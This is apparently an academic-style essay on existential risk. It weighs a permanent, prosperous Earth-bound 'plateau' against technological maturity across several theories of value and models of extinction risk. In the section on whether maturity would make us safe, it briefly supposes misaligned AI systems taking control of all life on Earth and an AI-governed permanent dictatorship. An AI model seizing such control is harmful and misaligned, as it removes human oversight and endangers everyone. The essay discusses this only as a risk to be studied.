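All these calculations assume that a mature future would be good. Flawed realization covers futures in which that assumption fails. Besides a world of unconscious machines, Bostrom imagines minds that are far less happy than they could have been, and vast numbers of very happy minds in a world that lacks some other crucial ingredient of value. He also describes a small population that ekes out a miserable existence in a wrecked ecosystem without using its great technological capabilities.

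He has nevertheless suggested, in a remark that *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes, that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best possible course over time. One argument for this is that spending on oneself has diminishing returns, while helping twice as many people remains about twice as good. A second house adds less to someone's life than the first, and a thousandth adds almost nothing. Once people are rich enough, even those with only a weak desire to do good might therefore spend most of their wealth on doing good.

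The paper gives several reasons to doubt this. Some selfish desires have no natural limit, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies as other people collect stamps. People who each want to be the richest in the world can compete for resources forever. People who spend their wealth on moral aims may be wrong about what is good and, for example, build endless temples to their favourite god. A dictator might discover what is morally valuable and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Different groups might also divide space between them, leaving some territories with wonderful societies and others with very little of value.

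These are good objections to the idea that a mature civilization would come close to the best possible future, but they weaken the case against the plateau less, because that case doesn't depend on coming close. If only a thousandth of the resources behind the 10³⁴ estimate went to good lives and the rest went to worthless monuments, the result would still be 10¹³ times as good as the plateau. That future would also count as a flawed realization if nobody could fix it. A future can therefore be an existential catastrophe compared with the best one and still be enormously better than another existential catastrophe.

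Whether the remaining resources would do harm matters much more. If one territory contained happy people and another of the same size contained people in constant agony, the size of space would no longer be enough to make the good outweigh the bad.

### Good or bad on balance

In the preprint *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus (2025) argues that we may have no idea whether the far future would be good on balance. Estimates like Bostrom's count future lives over periods of up to billions of years and assume that these lives are worth living, but forecasts become unreliable much sooner. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied political and economic predictions for 20 years and found that experts' accuracy fell toward chance about five years ahead. Kruus also draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who knew today what people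 will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. Popper concluded that we can't predict history either, since knowledge shapes it.

In the strong form of this view, we are entirely ignorant about the value of the far future. We should then consider a good future and an equally bad one equally likely, so the expected value is zero however many people there might be. Kruus compares this to betting a billion dollars on a fair coin. That bet is worth nothing on average, so it is worse than a bet with a 90% chance of winning ten dollars and a 10% chance of losing ten, which is worth eight dollars on average.

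This would greatly weaken the case for preventing extinction, but some of it would survive because extinction would still kill eight billion people. Kruus reconsiders a proposal to spend $250 billion on global health systems to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe. The original estimate assumed that extinction would mean losing 10¹⁶ years of life. If the far future counts for nothing in expectation, only the 4 × 10¹¹ years left to people alive today are lost, which is 25,000 times fewer. Kruus finds that the programme would then usually save fewer years of life per dollar than the best global health charities. Settling on the plateau would kill nobody, and we have supposed that life there is good for a billion years. If we are completely ignorant about what a mature civilization would do, the plateau is therefore better than a mature future, which has an expected value of zero.

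We don't seem to be completely ignorant, however. Even if we can't predict elections or economic growth, we can know that people generally prefer happiness to agony and try to arrange their lives accordingly. *Beyond Existential Risk* predicts that some people in the future will try to create as much good as possible, and that far fewer will try to create as much bad as possible. Kruus considers a related objection, that human lives are seldom worse than nothing, and replies that the future may also contain great numbers of animals and digital minds. This seems to me the more serious worry, since they could suffer without anyone intending it.

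Farmers keep animals for food rather than to make them suffer, yet many people think most farmed animals have bad lives. Bostrom allows that a mature civilization that failed to help suffering wild animals might be a flawed realization.

Kruus's weaker form requires only that we take our uncertainty into account. The case for preventing extinction can then be strong even if the future is only slightly more likely to be good than bad. If 10¹⁶ years of life are at stake, a 50.1% chance that they would be good on balance is enough, on most of the estimates, for the health programme to compete with the best charities. The chance needed falls as the population grows. For an expected value of 10¹⁴ lives, the lowest figure that Kruus counts as astronomical, it is about 50.01% for a future with 10¹⁸ people and 50.00000001% for one with 10²⁴.

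The same test applies to the plateau. Suppose a mature future would contain either 10³⁴ years of good life or 10³⁴ years of equally bad life, and let p be the chance that it is good. Its expected value is (2p − 1) × 10³⁴. If p exceeds one half by just 5 in 10¹⁶, this is ten times the value of the plateau, so settling for the plateau loses 90% of the expected value. If p falls short of one half by the same amount, the mature future is worse than extinction in expectation, and settling for the plateau is better. Nobody can estimate the chance of a good future to sixteen decimal places. This needn't worry someone who is fairly confident that the future would be good, but for anyone close to evenly divided, the large numbers make the judgment less stable.

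They also change which dangers matter most. Kruus concludes that under complete ignorance, only existential risks involving astronomical suffering remain astronomically important. The plateau isn't one of them, because its people can't create 10³⁴ years of misery, just as they can't create 10³⁴ years of happiness. If value is linear, most of the good humanity could achieve requires technology far beyond theirs, and perhaps full maturity. But having that technology doesn't ensure any of the good. The permanent dictatorship has all the technology, and its subjects are worse off than people on the plateau.

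## Does value keep growing with resources?

The prosperous plateau contains 10¹⁸ years of good life, but a civilization spread through space could have 10¹⁶ times as much. If value grows in proportion to the amount of good life, the plateau is worth almost nothing by comparison. Many people will find it hard to believe that a billion good years could be worth so little. They may think that extra lives matter less once there have been a great many, or that adding lives isn't what makes a future good.

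A plateau short of technological maturity can still be a catastrophe even if value has diminishing returns. If value grew with the square root of the years of life, a mature future would still be a hundred million times as good as the plateau. If value had a ceiling that no amount of life could exceed, the plateau might not be a catastrophe, depending on how high the ceiling is.

### A ceiling on value

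*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a simple theory of this kind, bounded total utilitarianism. We add up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, then put the total through a function that always rises but never passes a fixed limit. One such function is

V = 1 − e^(−N/k),

where N is the number of years of good life and the constant k determines how soon the returns diminish. The ceiling is 1. While N is far below k, V is roughly N/k, so twice as much life is almost twice as good. When N equals k, value has reached 63% of the ceiling, and another k years of life would close 63% of the remaining gap.

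*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines such percentages using gambles. A future has 63% of the value of the best future if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 63% chance of the best future and a 37% chance of extinction.

The table shows how close each of the five futures comes to the ceiling. It assumes that a year of life after the subsistence collapse is as good as a year on the plateau, which is generous, and that a year under the dictatorship is half as good.

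| Future | Equivalent years of good life | k = 10¹⁷ | k = 10¹⁸ | k = 10¹⁹ | k = 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early extinction | About 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Subsistence collapse | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| Prosperous plateau | 10¹⁸ | 99.995% | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| Permanent dictatorship | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 99.3% | 39% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Mature civilization | 10³⁴ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

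If maturity was certain, giving it up for the plateau loses a share e^(−10¹⁸/k) of the value. The loss exceeds 50% when k is above about 1.4 × 10¹⁸, and 90% when k is above about 9.5 × 10¹⁸. So knowing only that value has a ceiling isn't enough to determine whether the plateau is an existential catastrophe. The subsistence collapse loses more than 95% of the value in every column, so whether it counts as one depends much less on the level of the ceiling.

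If value has a ceiling, a tiny chance of reaching maturity is no longer enough to make foreclosing it a 90% loss. With linear value, a chance of about 9 in 10¹⁶ was enough. With k = 10²⁰, where the plateau has only 1% of the possible value, the chance would have to be about 9%. With k = 10¹⁸, foreclosing maturity would be only a 37% loss even if maturity had been certain.

With k = 10¹⁷, the plateau and the dictatorship are both almost perfect, because each contains so many years of life that halving the quality of each year hardly affects the total value. Someone who defends the plateau this way but thinks the dictatorship is terrible therefore needs a further reason, such as the importance of freedom, unless life under the dictatorship is hardly worth living.

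### Common-sense utopia

The main support for a low ceiling on value is the intuition that some fairly small futures are already about as good as we could want. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion people, who can live on Earth or elsewhere, join many different cultures, and do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. The paper allows that, from a common-sense perspective, this world has at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future.

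Moorhouse and MacAskill call one view that supports this judgment "easygoing liberalism". On this view, what matters is that people can live the lives they want, so wealth and freedom are basically enough.

The common-sense utopia, however, has a hundred times as many people at any time as the plateau, and its science and technology continue to advance. If it lasted for a billion years, it would contain 10²⁰ years of life. With k = 10¹⁹, it would reach 99.995% of the ceiling, while the plateau would reach only 9.5%. One can therefore consistently think both that the utopia is nearly as good as any future could be and that settling for the plateau is an existential catastrophe.

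But this combination implies that, with k = 10¹⁹, a 10% chance of the utopia and a 90% chance of painless extinction is slightly better than a guaranteed plateau, even if lives in the two societies are equally good. Most people who would refuse to gamble the utopia for something larger would probably refuse this gamble too. If so, their intuitions support a ceiling low enough that the plateau's value comes fairly close to it.

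Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that we should trust such intuitions. People often think one more thing would make their lives almost perfect, then get it and find they still have plenty of room for improvement. We may make the same mistake about whole societies. We may also be bad at imagining scale. A larger society wouldn't necessarily make its existing members any happier, so people in a small one might never notice that anything was missing.

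These are reasons for caution, but they don't show that value is linear in resources. If nobody on the plateau would be better off in a larger civilization, a defender of the plateau can reply that this is why its small size doesn't matter much. The two sides disagree about whether it matters that additional happy people never exist, and the fact that we don't feel their absence doesn't settle the question.

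### What the ceiling covers

*Beyond Existential Risk* objects that a ceiling on value would have to fall within a fairly small range to make near-best futures easy to reach and still leave a strong case for protecting the long-term future. Most futures won't come near a ceiling that is too high, and we may already be close to one that is too low. For instance, if k were 10¹¹, the 4 × 10¹¹ years of life left to people alive today would take us 98% of the way to the ceiling, and it would hardly matter whether anyone lived afterwards.

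Any k between about 10¹³ and 4 × 10¹⁷ puts the plateau above 90% of the ceiling while leaving almost all the value to later generations. This is a reasonably wide range, covering more than four orders of magnitude. It would be narrow if we had no idea whether k should be nearer 10¹⁰ or 10⁴⁰, but we have some idea from our intuitions about the utopia.

A more serious question is whether the ceiling applies to humanity or to the whole universe. If it applies to the universe, what we should do today depends on how well people lived in ancient societies and how well aliens are doing in distant galaxies. *Beyond Existential Risk* finds this absurd. It adds that if there are many alien civilizations, humanity can change total value only slightly, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over such a small change. Someone with bounded values should then act very much like someone with linear values,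 and the plateau is again almost worthless compared with maturity.

Whether this follows depends on how the curve flattens. Suppose there are B years of good life elsewhere. With the function used above, this background multiplies every difference that humanity can make by e^(−B/k). All the differences shrink in the same proportion, so if k is 10¹⁷, the plateau still secures 99.995% of what humanity could add. Compare a curve that flattens more slowly:

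V = N/(N + k).

On this curve, B years of life elsewhere have the same effect on our comparison as adding B to k. With k = 10¹⁷ and nothing elsewhere, the plateau secures 91% of the value. With 10⁴⁰ years of life elsewhere, it secures one part in 10¹⁶, the same as if value were linear. So two people who agree on the ceiling and on the number of aliens could still disagree about how much the plateau secures, if only one of them counts alien life toward the ceiling.

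Moorhouse and MacAskill consider placing the ceiling on the difference that humanity makes, which would make distant aliens irrelevant. But such a view can rank one choice above a second even when the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value and a better chance of reaching some. This seems wrong if we care about how good the universe is, although it may not trouble someone who cares instead about what humanity contributes.

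### Happiness and suffering under a ceiling

The examples so far have contained only good lives. If a future also contains suffering, we could subtract the bad from the good and apply the function to the result, or apply the function to each and then subtract. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with one that has 5 units of good and no bad. If we subtract first, we compare 9 with 5 and prefer the future with some suffering. If we apply the function to each first, with k equal to 1 unit, the future with some suffering scores 0.99995 − 0.632, or about 0.37, and the future without suffering scores 0.993, so we prefer the one without suffering.

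Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling has strange results on a large scale. A million galaxies of happiness and a million galaxies of equally intense suffering cancel out, so together they are worth nothing. If a common-sense utopia around a single star would be near the ceiling by itself, adding one to this future brings the whole future near the ceiling.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural to keep separate totals, but separate totals can make the plateau far better than a mature civilization. Let k be 10¹⁷, and suppose that a civilization in space has 10³⁴ years of good life and 10¹⁸ years of suffering, so that only one year in 10¹⁶ is bad. The happiness has reached its ceiling and the suffering has nearly reached its own, so the two almost cancel and the civilization is worth almost nothing. A plateau without suffering has 99.995% of the best possible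 value. Similarly, if rival groups divide space, only a few of them need to do much good for a future to approach a low ceiling, as long as none of the others do much harm.

It is hard to believe that the badness of suffering has any limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical "Common-sense Infernotopia", in which the resources of the whole solar system support beings who live very long lives in excruciating pain. Suppose we could use a technology that would either make this hell ten times as large or bring civilization to a painless end before it began. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, we should use the technology only if the chance of the painless end is above 90%. The paper describes this as at least fairly plausible, even though making a wonderful society ten times as large doesn't seem to make it nearly ten times as good.

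Suppose there is a low limit to how good a future can be, but no limit to how bad. There are about 10²² star systems within reach, so if the common-sense utopia is close to the upper limit, the worst feasible future is more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. If the chance of that worst future is greater than one in 10²², humanity's survival is bad in expectation. The paper treats this as a difficulty for bounded value, since it implies that promoting extinction might be one of the best things we could do.

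People on the plateau live well and can't fill other star systems with suffering. Staying there would secure most of the attainable good and avoid the worst possible outcome, so on these values, permanently losing maturity would be a benefit. Anyone who finds that conclusion as implausible as the case for extinction has a reason to reject the low ceiling on good or to place some limit on how much suffering can count.

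### Average and critical-level views

Other theories, including the average view, change how we count people. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give the example of ten billion people, each with a wellbeing of 1. We could raise everyone to 2, or leave them as they are and create any number of new people at 1.5. On the total view, creating enough new people is better, but on the average view, raising everyone to 2 is always better, because the new people cannot bring the average above 1.5.

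To apply this to the plateau, suppose that people so far have had an average wellbeing of 1 and that lives on the plateau are worth 10. Extinction now would leave the average at 1, whereas 10¹⁶ plateau lives would raise it to almost 10. If lives in a mature civilization were also worth 10, losing maturity would barely change the average. If they were worth 20, settling on the plateau would lower the average by about 10 points, 53% of the 19 points lost through extinction. For the loss to reach 90% of that from extinction, mature lives would have to be worth about 91, over nine times as much as the already good lives on the plateau.

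This calculation leaves out everyone except humans. Let there be Z others who will have lived whatever we do, with an average wellbeing of c. If humanity adds X people with an average wellbeing of w, the overall average becomes

c + (w − c) × X/(X + Z).

The second term is the value humanity adds. It has the same shape as the slowly flattening curve above, with the size of the background population in place of k. While X is much smaller than Z, the term is roughly proportional to X, so adding twice as many people is almost twice as good, provided they are better off than the background average.

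Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is much larger than the present human population. At any time in its recent history, Earth has had trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects and other animals. Even if we count only a trillion vertebrates at a time, each living for a year, there would have been 10²⁰ of them over the past hundred million years. If human lives are better than theirs, the plateau's 10¹⁶ lives would raise the average only about a ten-thousandth as much as 10³² equally good lives in space would. So on the average view, the plateau loses 99.99% of the value if these animals count fully, and almost nothing if only humans count.

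One could reply that a mouse should count for less than a person in the average. If each animal counted for a ten-thousandth of a person, the background would shrink to the equivalent of 10¹⁶ people, and the plateau would secure half the value. Whether the plateau is an existential catastrophe could then depend on how much weight we give to animals that died long ago.

Tarsney and Thomas prove that, as the background grows, the average view comes to rank our options in the same way as a critical-level view whose critical level, c, is the background's average wellbeing. A critical-level view values a population by adding up w − c for everyone in it, where w is a person's wellbeing. How large the background must be depends on the populations we are comparing. Earth's past animals would make the value of extra people grow almost linearly up to populations well below 10²⁰, but for a civilization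 of 10³² people, the background would probably have to include aliens. The result also holds for variable-value views, which resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones.

Critical-level views have usually been attractive because they avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. If the critical level is above zero, adding lives that are barely worth living makes the world worse. With a critical level of 5 and lives worth 10 in both futures, the conclusion about the plateau is the same as with linear value. Extinction is terrible, and the plateau is almost as bad because it has so few of the possible lives.

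With a critical level of 12, the plateau is worse than extinction, because each of its lives counts as −2 even though the people who live them are glad to be alive. Losing maturity might then be a disaster both because the plateau has negative value and because it replaces mature lives worth 20, which would each have counted as +8. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a future full of happy but very short-lived beings might be bad on such a view. A mature civilization that ran vast numbers of digital workers, each for a single task, could therefore be far worse than the plateau.

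### Person-affecting views

Person-affecting views hold that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen explain why these views usually don't count the astronomical number of people who might live in the future. Almost anything we do changes which people are later born. If existing can't be better or worse for someone than never existing, we can benefit only people who already exist, and perhaps some who will exist very soon.

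Early extinction is still a catastrophe on this view because it kills everyone alive, but the loss is the billions of lives cut short, not the 10¹⁶ or 10³² lives that never begin. The plateau cuts no lives short, and nobody who would have lived in space is worse off for never having existed, so giving up maturity doesn't seem to be a serious loss.

This changes if people alive today could live to see technological maturity and then have the enormously long lives Bostrom describes, limited only by resources. Gustafsson and Kosonen ask whether any of them might have such a life.

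Gustafsson and Kosonen begin with medicine that stops ageing. In the United States in 2019, people aged 30 had a 0.13% chance of dying within a year. If that risk stayed the same as they aged, they would have a 27% chance of living another 1,000 years but only a 0.00022% chance of living another 10,000, and would live for about 770 more years on average. The medicine might not work, but they calculate that if its chance of success is above 8%, a 30-year-old can expect more years of life after the next century than during it.

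That would be an enormous change in a person's prospects, but not an astronomical one, and a civilization that stopped advancing somewhat beyond our level might have the same medicine. To expect a million years of life, a person would need an annual risk of death of at most one in a million. Freezing people's brains and reviving them later doesn't solve this problem, since a revived brain could still be destroyed in an accident.

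Computer emulation might let the value of your life keep growing with resources. If someone scanned your brain and ran it on a computer, the emulation could last for as long as people kept it running. This might not benefit you, because the emulation might not be conscious, and even if it were, it might not continue your life in the way that matters. Over a million years, it would probably discard its memories of your life to make room for more useful ones. If survival requires direct links of memory, you would then have little stake in the later part of its life, but you might have a stake in all of it if a chain of overlapping links is enough.

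Suppose the chain is enough, and a person has 50 years left and a 1% chance of becoming an emulation that lives happily for a million years. That chance is worth 10,000 years in expectation, so settling on a plateau without emulations would lose more than 99% of the person's expected years of life. If the chance were about one in 2,200, the loss would be 90%. These chances are small but far larger than the 9 in 10¹⁶ that appeared with linear value, and they concern people already alive.

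Copying minds can raise the stakes further. The blog post *person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) considers splitting one mind into two. If both count as continuations of the original person, the population of people whose interests matter can grow without limit. The usual arguments about vast numbers then apply again, provided that people widely create new minds from existing ones. Copying makes little difference if splitting a mind is a kind of death.

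On a person-affecting view, this route to astronomical value requires emulation to arrive while some people alive today are still living. If it arrives later, today's people lose nothing when humanity settles on the plateau, so reaching maturity a generation too late may be as bad as never reaching it. The total view does not depend on timing in this way. Bostrom can treat a delay of several million years as brief because he counts people whenever they live.

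Longtermism is roughly the view that the far future matters most in our decisions. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson argues that rejecting it whatever the facts turn out to be leads to severe theoretical problems, probably worse than those of accepting it. Wilkinson thinks disputing the facts is a more promising way to reject it. Someone who doubts that the plateau is a catastrophe but wants to keep the total view can also dispute the facts, but they would need to be confident that space settlement and emulation will fail.

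### Suffering-focused views

Some person-affecting views hold that creating a miserable person makes the world worse, but creating a happy person doesn't make it better. A mature civilization with 10³² people would almost certainly include some miserable lives. On these views, its happy lives couldn't make up for them, so preventing such a future can matter enormously.

Views that give special weight to suffering can reach the same conclusion without being person-affecting. Suppose a year of agony is as bad as a thousand ordinary good years are good. A population is then good on balance only if fewer than about one year in a thousand is agony. If the proportion is 0.05%, the average year is worth about half a good year. If it is 0.2%, the average year is about as bad as a good year is good. A mature civilization multiplies either result by 10¹⁶ compared with a plateau that has the same proportion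 of agony. So a moderate view of this kind can treat the plateau as almost as bad as extinction or as far better than maturity, depending on a small difference in how common agony is.

The extreme version gives no positive weight to happiness. On this view, painless extinction is better than any future that contains suffering, and the plateau is better than a mature civilization with more total suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that from some suffering-focused perspectives, the only good outcome might be to leave most of the reachable universe empty as a permanent nature preserve. The plateau also leaves it empty, but only because its people can't get there.

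Wild animal suffering makes even this verdict uncertain. On the plateau, animals could suffer in the wild for a billion years, and people may never have the means to relieve it. A mature civilization would be better equipped to help. Someone mainly concerned with suffering therefore has to weigh the plateau against a mature civilization that might end the suffering on Earth or spread it to other planets.

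## How much technology does survival require?

So far, we have assumed that the prosperous plateau lasts for a billion years. If a society without mature technology would probably die out much sooner, its people need better technology to survive that long, whether or not they want starships or emulated minds. This should matter even to someone who thinks a billion good years on Earth are about as much as we could want.

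### Small risks over a long time

An asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption could end human history. Bostrom thinks this is very unlikely to happen in the next hundred years, since humanity has survived such hazards for hundreds of thousands of years. That record is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to study it if humanity had died out. The brightening Sun will make Earth uninhabitable, but perhaps not for another billion years.

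A risk that hardly matters in one century can be decisive over ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, the chance of surviving the next i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of further centuries:

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r.

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the natural existential risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000 and the total existential risk at 1 in 6. The philosopher David Thorstad discusses these figures in *High risk, low reward*. If humanity faced only a constant natural risk, we could expect to survive about a million more years, a thousandth of the time Earth has left. We could expect five centuries if the total risk stayed constant and every catastrophe meant extinction.

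The natural figure has some independent support. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites a 2019 estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 per year. The estimate draws on the history of large natural catastrophes and on how long other mammal species survive. If natural risks were the only ones, we could expect to survive at least 870,000 more years.

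The table shows how safe a society on Earth would have to be to last as long as the plateau.

| Risk of extinction per century | Expected survival within Earth's billion years | Chance of lasting the full billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 500 years | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 years | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million years | Practically zero |
| 1 in 10 million | 630 million years | 37% |
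| 1 in 100 million | 950 million years | 90% |

Estimates of total risk as high as Ord's aren't unusual. Bostrom wrote that 10–20% for this century was fairly typical. An informal poll at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, although the participants weren't necessarily representative of experts. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, or 9.5% over a century. All these numbers rely heavily on subjective judgment.

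These risk estimates are also for a world that keeps inventing new technologies. Bostrom thinks most of the biggest risks come from technologies that nobody has built yet, so a society that stopped inventing now wouldn't face a 1 in 6 risk in every later century. But it would still have nuclear weapons, and its biologists could still engineer pathogens. Its risk per century would presumably be somewhere between 1 in 6 and the natural risk of 1 in 10,000, which is far too high for a plateau to last a billion years.

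### Protection without maturity

If people on the plateau could reduce their risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million per century, their expected survival would rise from a million years to 630 million. A population of a billion would gain about 6 × 10¹⁷ years of life without anyone leaving Earth.

Reducing risk can bring a large gain even if value isn't linear. On the bounded theory with k = 10¹⁷, a full billion years on the plateau is almost perfect. But at a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, the plateau's expected value is only about 1% of what is possible, compared with 91% at a risk of 1 in 10 million. Earth-scale value can therefore justify a great deal of protective technology, and people who think the plateau would be good enough have as much reason as anyone to want that technology.

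This technology could still fall well short of maturity. Stockpiling food would help people survive an asteroid impact, and full safety would require deflecting large asteroids, but neither needs an economy close to the maximum feasible. The Sun will eventually force people to leave Earth to survive, but moving a civilization elsewhere may not require maturity either. Any value they create after leaving falls outside Earth's billion years, so it belongs to the argument about space.

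Protective technology can also be dangerous. Thorstad notes that leading pessimists about existential risk, including Ord, oppose research into asteroid deflection. A system that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one toward it, and its likely mining and military uses make that more probable. If deflection removed all natural risk but had a 1 in 5,000 chance per century of destroying humanity, it would cut expected survival from a million years to half a million.

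The value of life on Earth could justify going all the way to maturity, depending on how safe people can become without it. Suppose the risk on every plateau stays at 1 in 10,000 per century, a mature civilization would be safe on Earth for the full billion years, and a failed attempt to reach maturity means extinction. With linear value, the attempt is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.1% chance of success. But if people on the plateau could reduce their risk to 1 in 10 million per century, the attempt would need at least a 63% chance.

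### The rocket in midair

Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket. A rocket can stay on the launch pad for a long time, although wind and weather will eventually destroy it, and it can drift in space for a very long time. In midair, it is burning fuel that will soon run out. Using just enough fuel to hover would keep it in one place for longer, but it would then crash. The best policy is to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity, even though this makes the rocket's state less sustainable for a while. Bostrom concludes that humanity should look for a sustainable trajectory rather than a sustainable state.

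The subsistence collapse resembles a return to humanity's starting point. A constant population of five million, facing only natural risks, would last about a million years and live 5 × 10¹² years of life in total. That is a thousandth of the total if it lasted a billion years.

The plateau may not resemble hovering. A hovering rocket must crash when its fuel runs out, but a society that recycles its materials and has a risk of 1 in 10 million per century isn't running out of anything. We can use the analogy to decide what to do if the middle is unstable, but it doesn't show that every stopping place short of maturity is.

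Bostrom also doesn't conclude that we should hurry. Engineers can calculate the best rate of fuel consumption for a rocket, but nobody knows how to minimize existential risk. Perhaps any civilization that acquires certain technologies before it has enough insight and coordination will destroy itself.

### The time of perils

If the danger doesn't end, surviving one dangerous century mostly gives us the chance to face another. Thorstad uses a simple model, due to Ord, to show how much this matters. Every century has the same value v and the same risk r, and every catastrophe is an extinction. The expected value of the future is then

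v × (1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, this is only four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1%, it is 999.

Now suppose we reduce the risk in this century by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing any later risk. Our chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If we survive, we get this century and the expected value of everything afterwards, which together come to v/r. The gain is therefore

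f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whatever the initial risk, so cutting it from 20% to 10% is worth as much as cutting it from 2% to 1%. Even eliminating the risk for this century is worth only one century of human life. On the plateau, that would be 10¹¹ person-years, a ten-millionth of the 10¹⁸ at stake in Parfit's picture of a billion-year history.

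Reducing risk is worth more if later centuries are better than ours. Thorstad considers value that grows with the cube of time, as it might if people spread through space at a constant speed in every direction. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 60 times the value of the present century when the risk per century, r, is 20%, and about 75 billion times when r is 0.02%. The prospect of settling space adds a lot in both cases, but far more if people are likely to survive long enough to do it.

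A high risk today is compatible with a very long future if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilizations pass through a "time of perils", in which they have the power to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to control it. Suppose this lasts for N centuries with a risk of r in each, after which the risk falls permanently. If L is the expected value of the safe period, the gain from cutting this century's risk by a fraction f becomes

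f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × L.

The first part is never worth more than one century. The second is the product of the extra chance of surviving this century, the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, and the value of what follows. With a risk of 20% during the dangerous centuries, Thorstad finds that a 10% cut in risk is worth the following.

| Risk per century after the perils | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
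|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The time of perils has to be short as well as temporary. If you had a 20% chance of dying each day of one weekend, followed by a long and happy life, you should spend a lot to get through the weekend safely. If the danger lasted for a year, you would almost certainly die whatever you did, so you might do better to enjoy the time you had.

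A final risk of 0.01% per century equals Ord's estimate of natural risk. So even if people eliminated every danger of their own making, they would stay in the bottom row of the table unless they could also protect themselves from nature. If the final risk were 1 in 10 million, a 10% cut followed by one more dangerous century would be worth about 100,000v without anyone leaving Earth. This value comes from the fall in risk, so people on a safe enough plateau would get all of it.

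The model also affects how we judge the plateau. If the risk would otherwise stay at 20% per century forever and each century has the same value, settling on a plateau with a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century multiplies the expected value of the future by about 2,500.

### Would maturity make us safe?

Bostrom thinks a civilization that reached maturity in good condition would probably face little risk. Once it had many self-sustaining colonies, a disaster on a single planet couldn't kill everyone. It would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover. Superintelligent advisers could help it foresee and prevent more dangers.

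Thorstad doubts that colonies would bring safety soon. They would protect humanity well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, since these are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But on Ord's estimates, natural risks make up only about 0.06% of total existential risk. Most of the rest comes from dangers such as engineered pathogens and AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. An AI system that had taken control of all life on Earth could probably deal with a few colonists on Mars, and a group that could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably carry it to another planet. Thorstad accepts that colonies many light years apart might have years to prepare for a spreading disaster, but building them will take many millennia.

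This objection is about timing, so Thorstad and Bostrom could both be right. Maturity might be very safe and still take too long to reach. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has an 11% chance of surviving for ten centuries and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving for fifty.

Bostrom's point about dangerous technologies is harder to assess. Few new weapons would surprise a mature civilization, but by definition it could quickly and easily build almost any possible weapon, so its safety would depend on controlling what it already knew.

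Coordination could provide that control. Bostrom argues that if a mature civilization is bound to decline unless it can coordinate, then any mature civilization that has avoided a flawed realization must be able to coordinate. This is true, but only because he would classify the uncoordinated civilization as a flawed realization. We can't infer from it how likely a civilization is to reach maturity with the coordination it needs.

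Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its power. Thorstad asks how much that could achieve. One form of wisdom is unity, since a united humanity would care about everyone's safety, whereas each country now cares mainly about its own citizens. For a country with 5% of the world's population, caring about everyone would multiply the number of people it considers by twenty, which would make existential risk at most twenty times as important to it. The increase would be smaller for India and China, which each have more than 15%. Thorstad finds this far short of what a time of perils requires. He leaves open whether advanced AI could end the danger by putting civilization under the control of a single entity. This might work, but if the entity governed badly and nobody could remove it, the result would be a permanent dictatorship.

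### The urn of inventions

Technology can protect us only if we survive inventing it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. We haven't drawn a black ball so far, which he attributes to luck rather than care. We also have no way to uninvent a technology.

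Nuclear weapons could have been more dangerous if they had been easier to make. They require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Governments might try to keep this secret, but other physicists would discover it. Even in his optimistic version, people destroy many cities, and governments ban glass and batteries and carry out constant surveillance.

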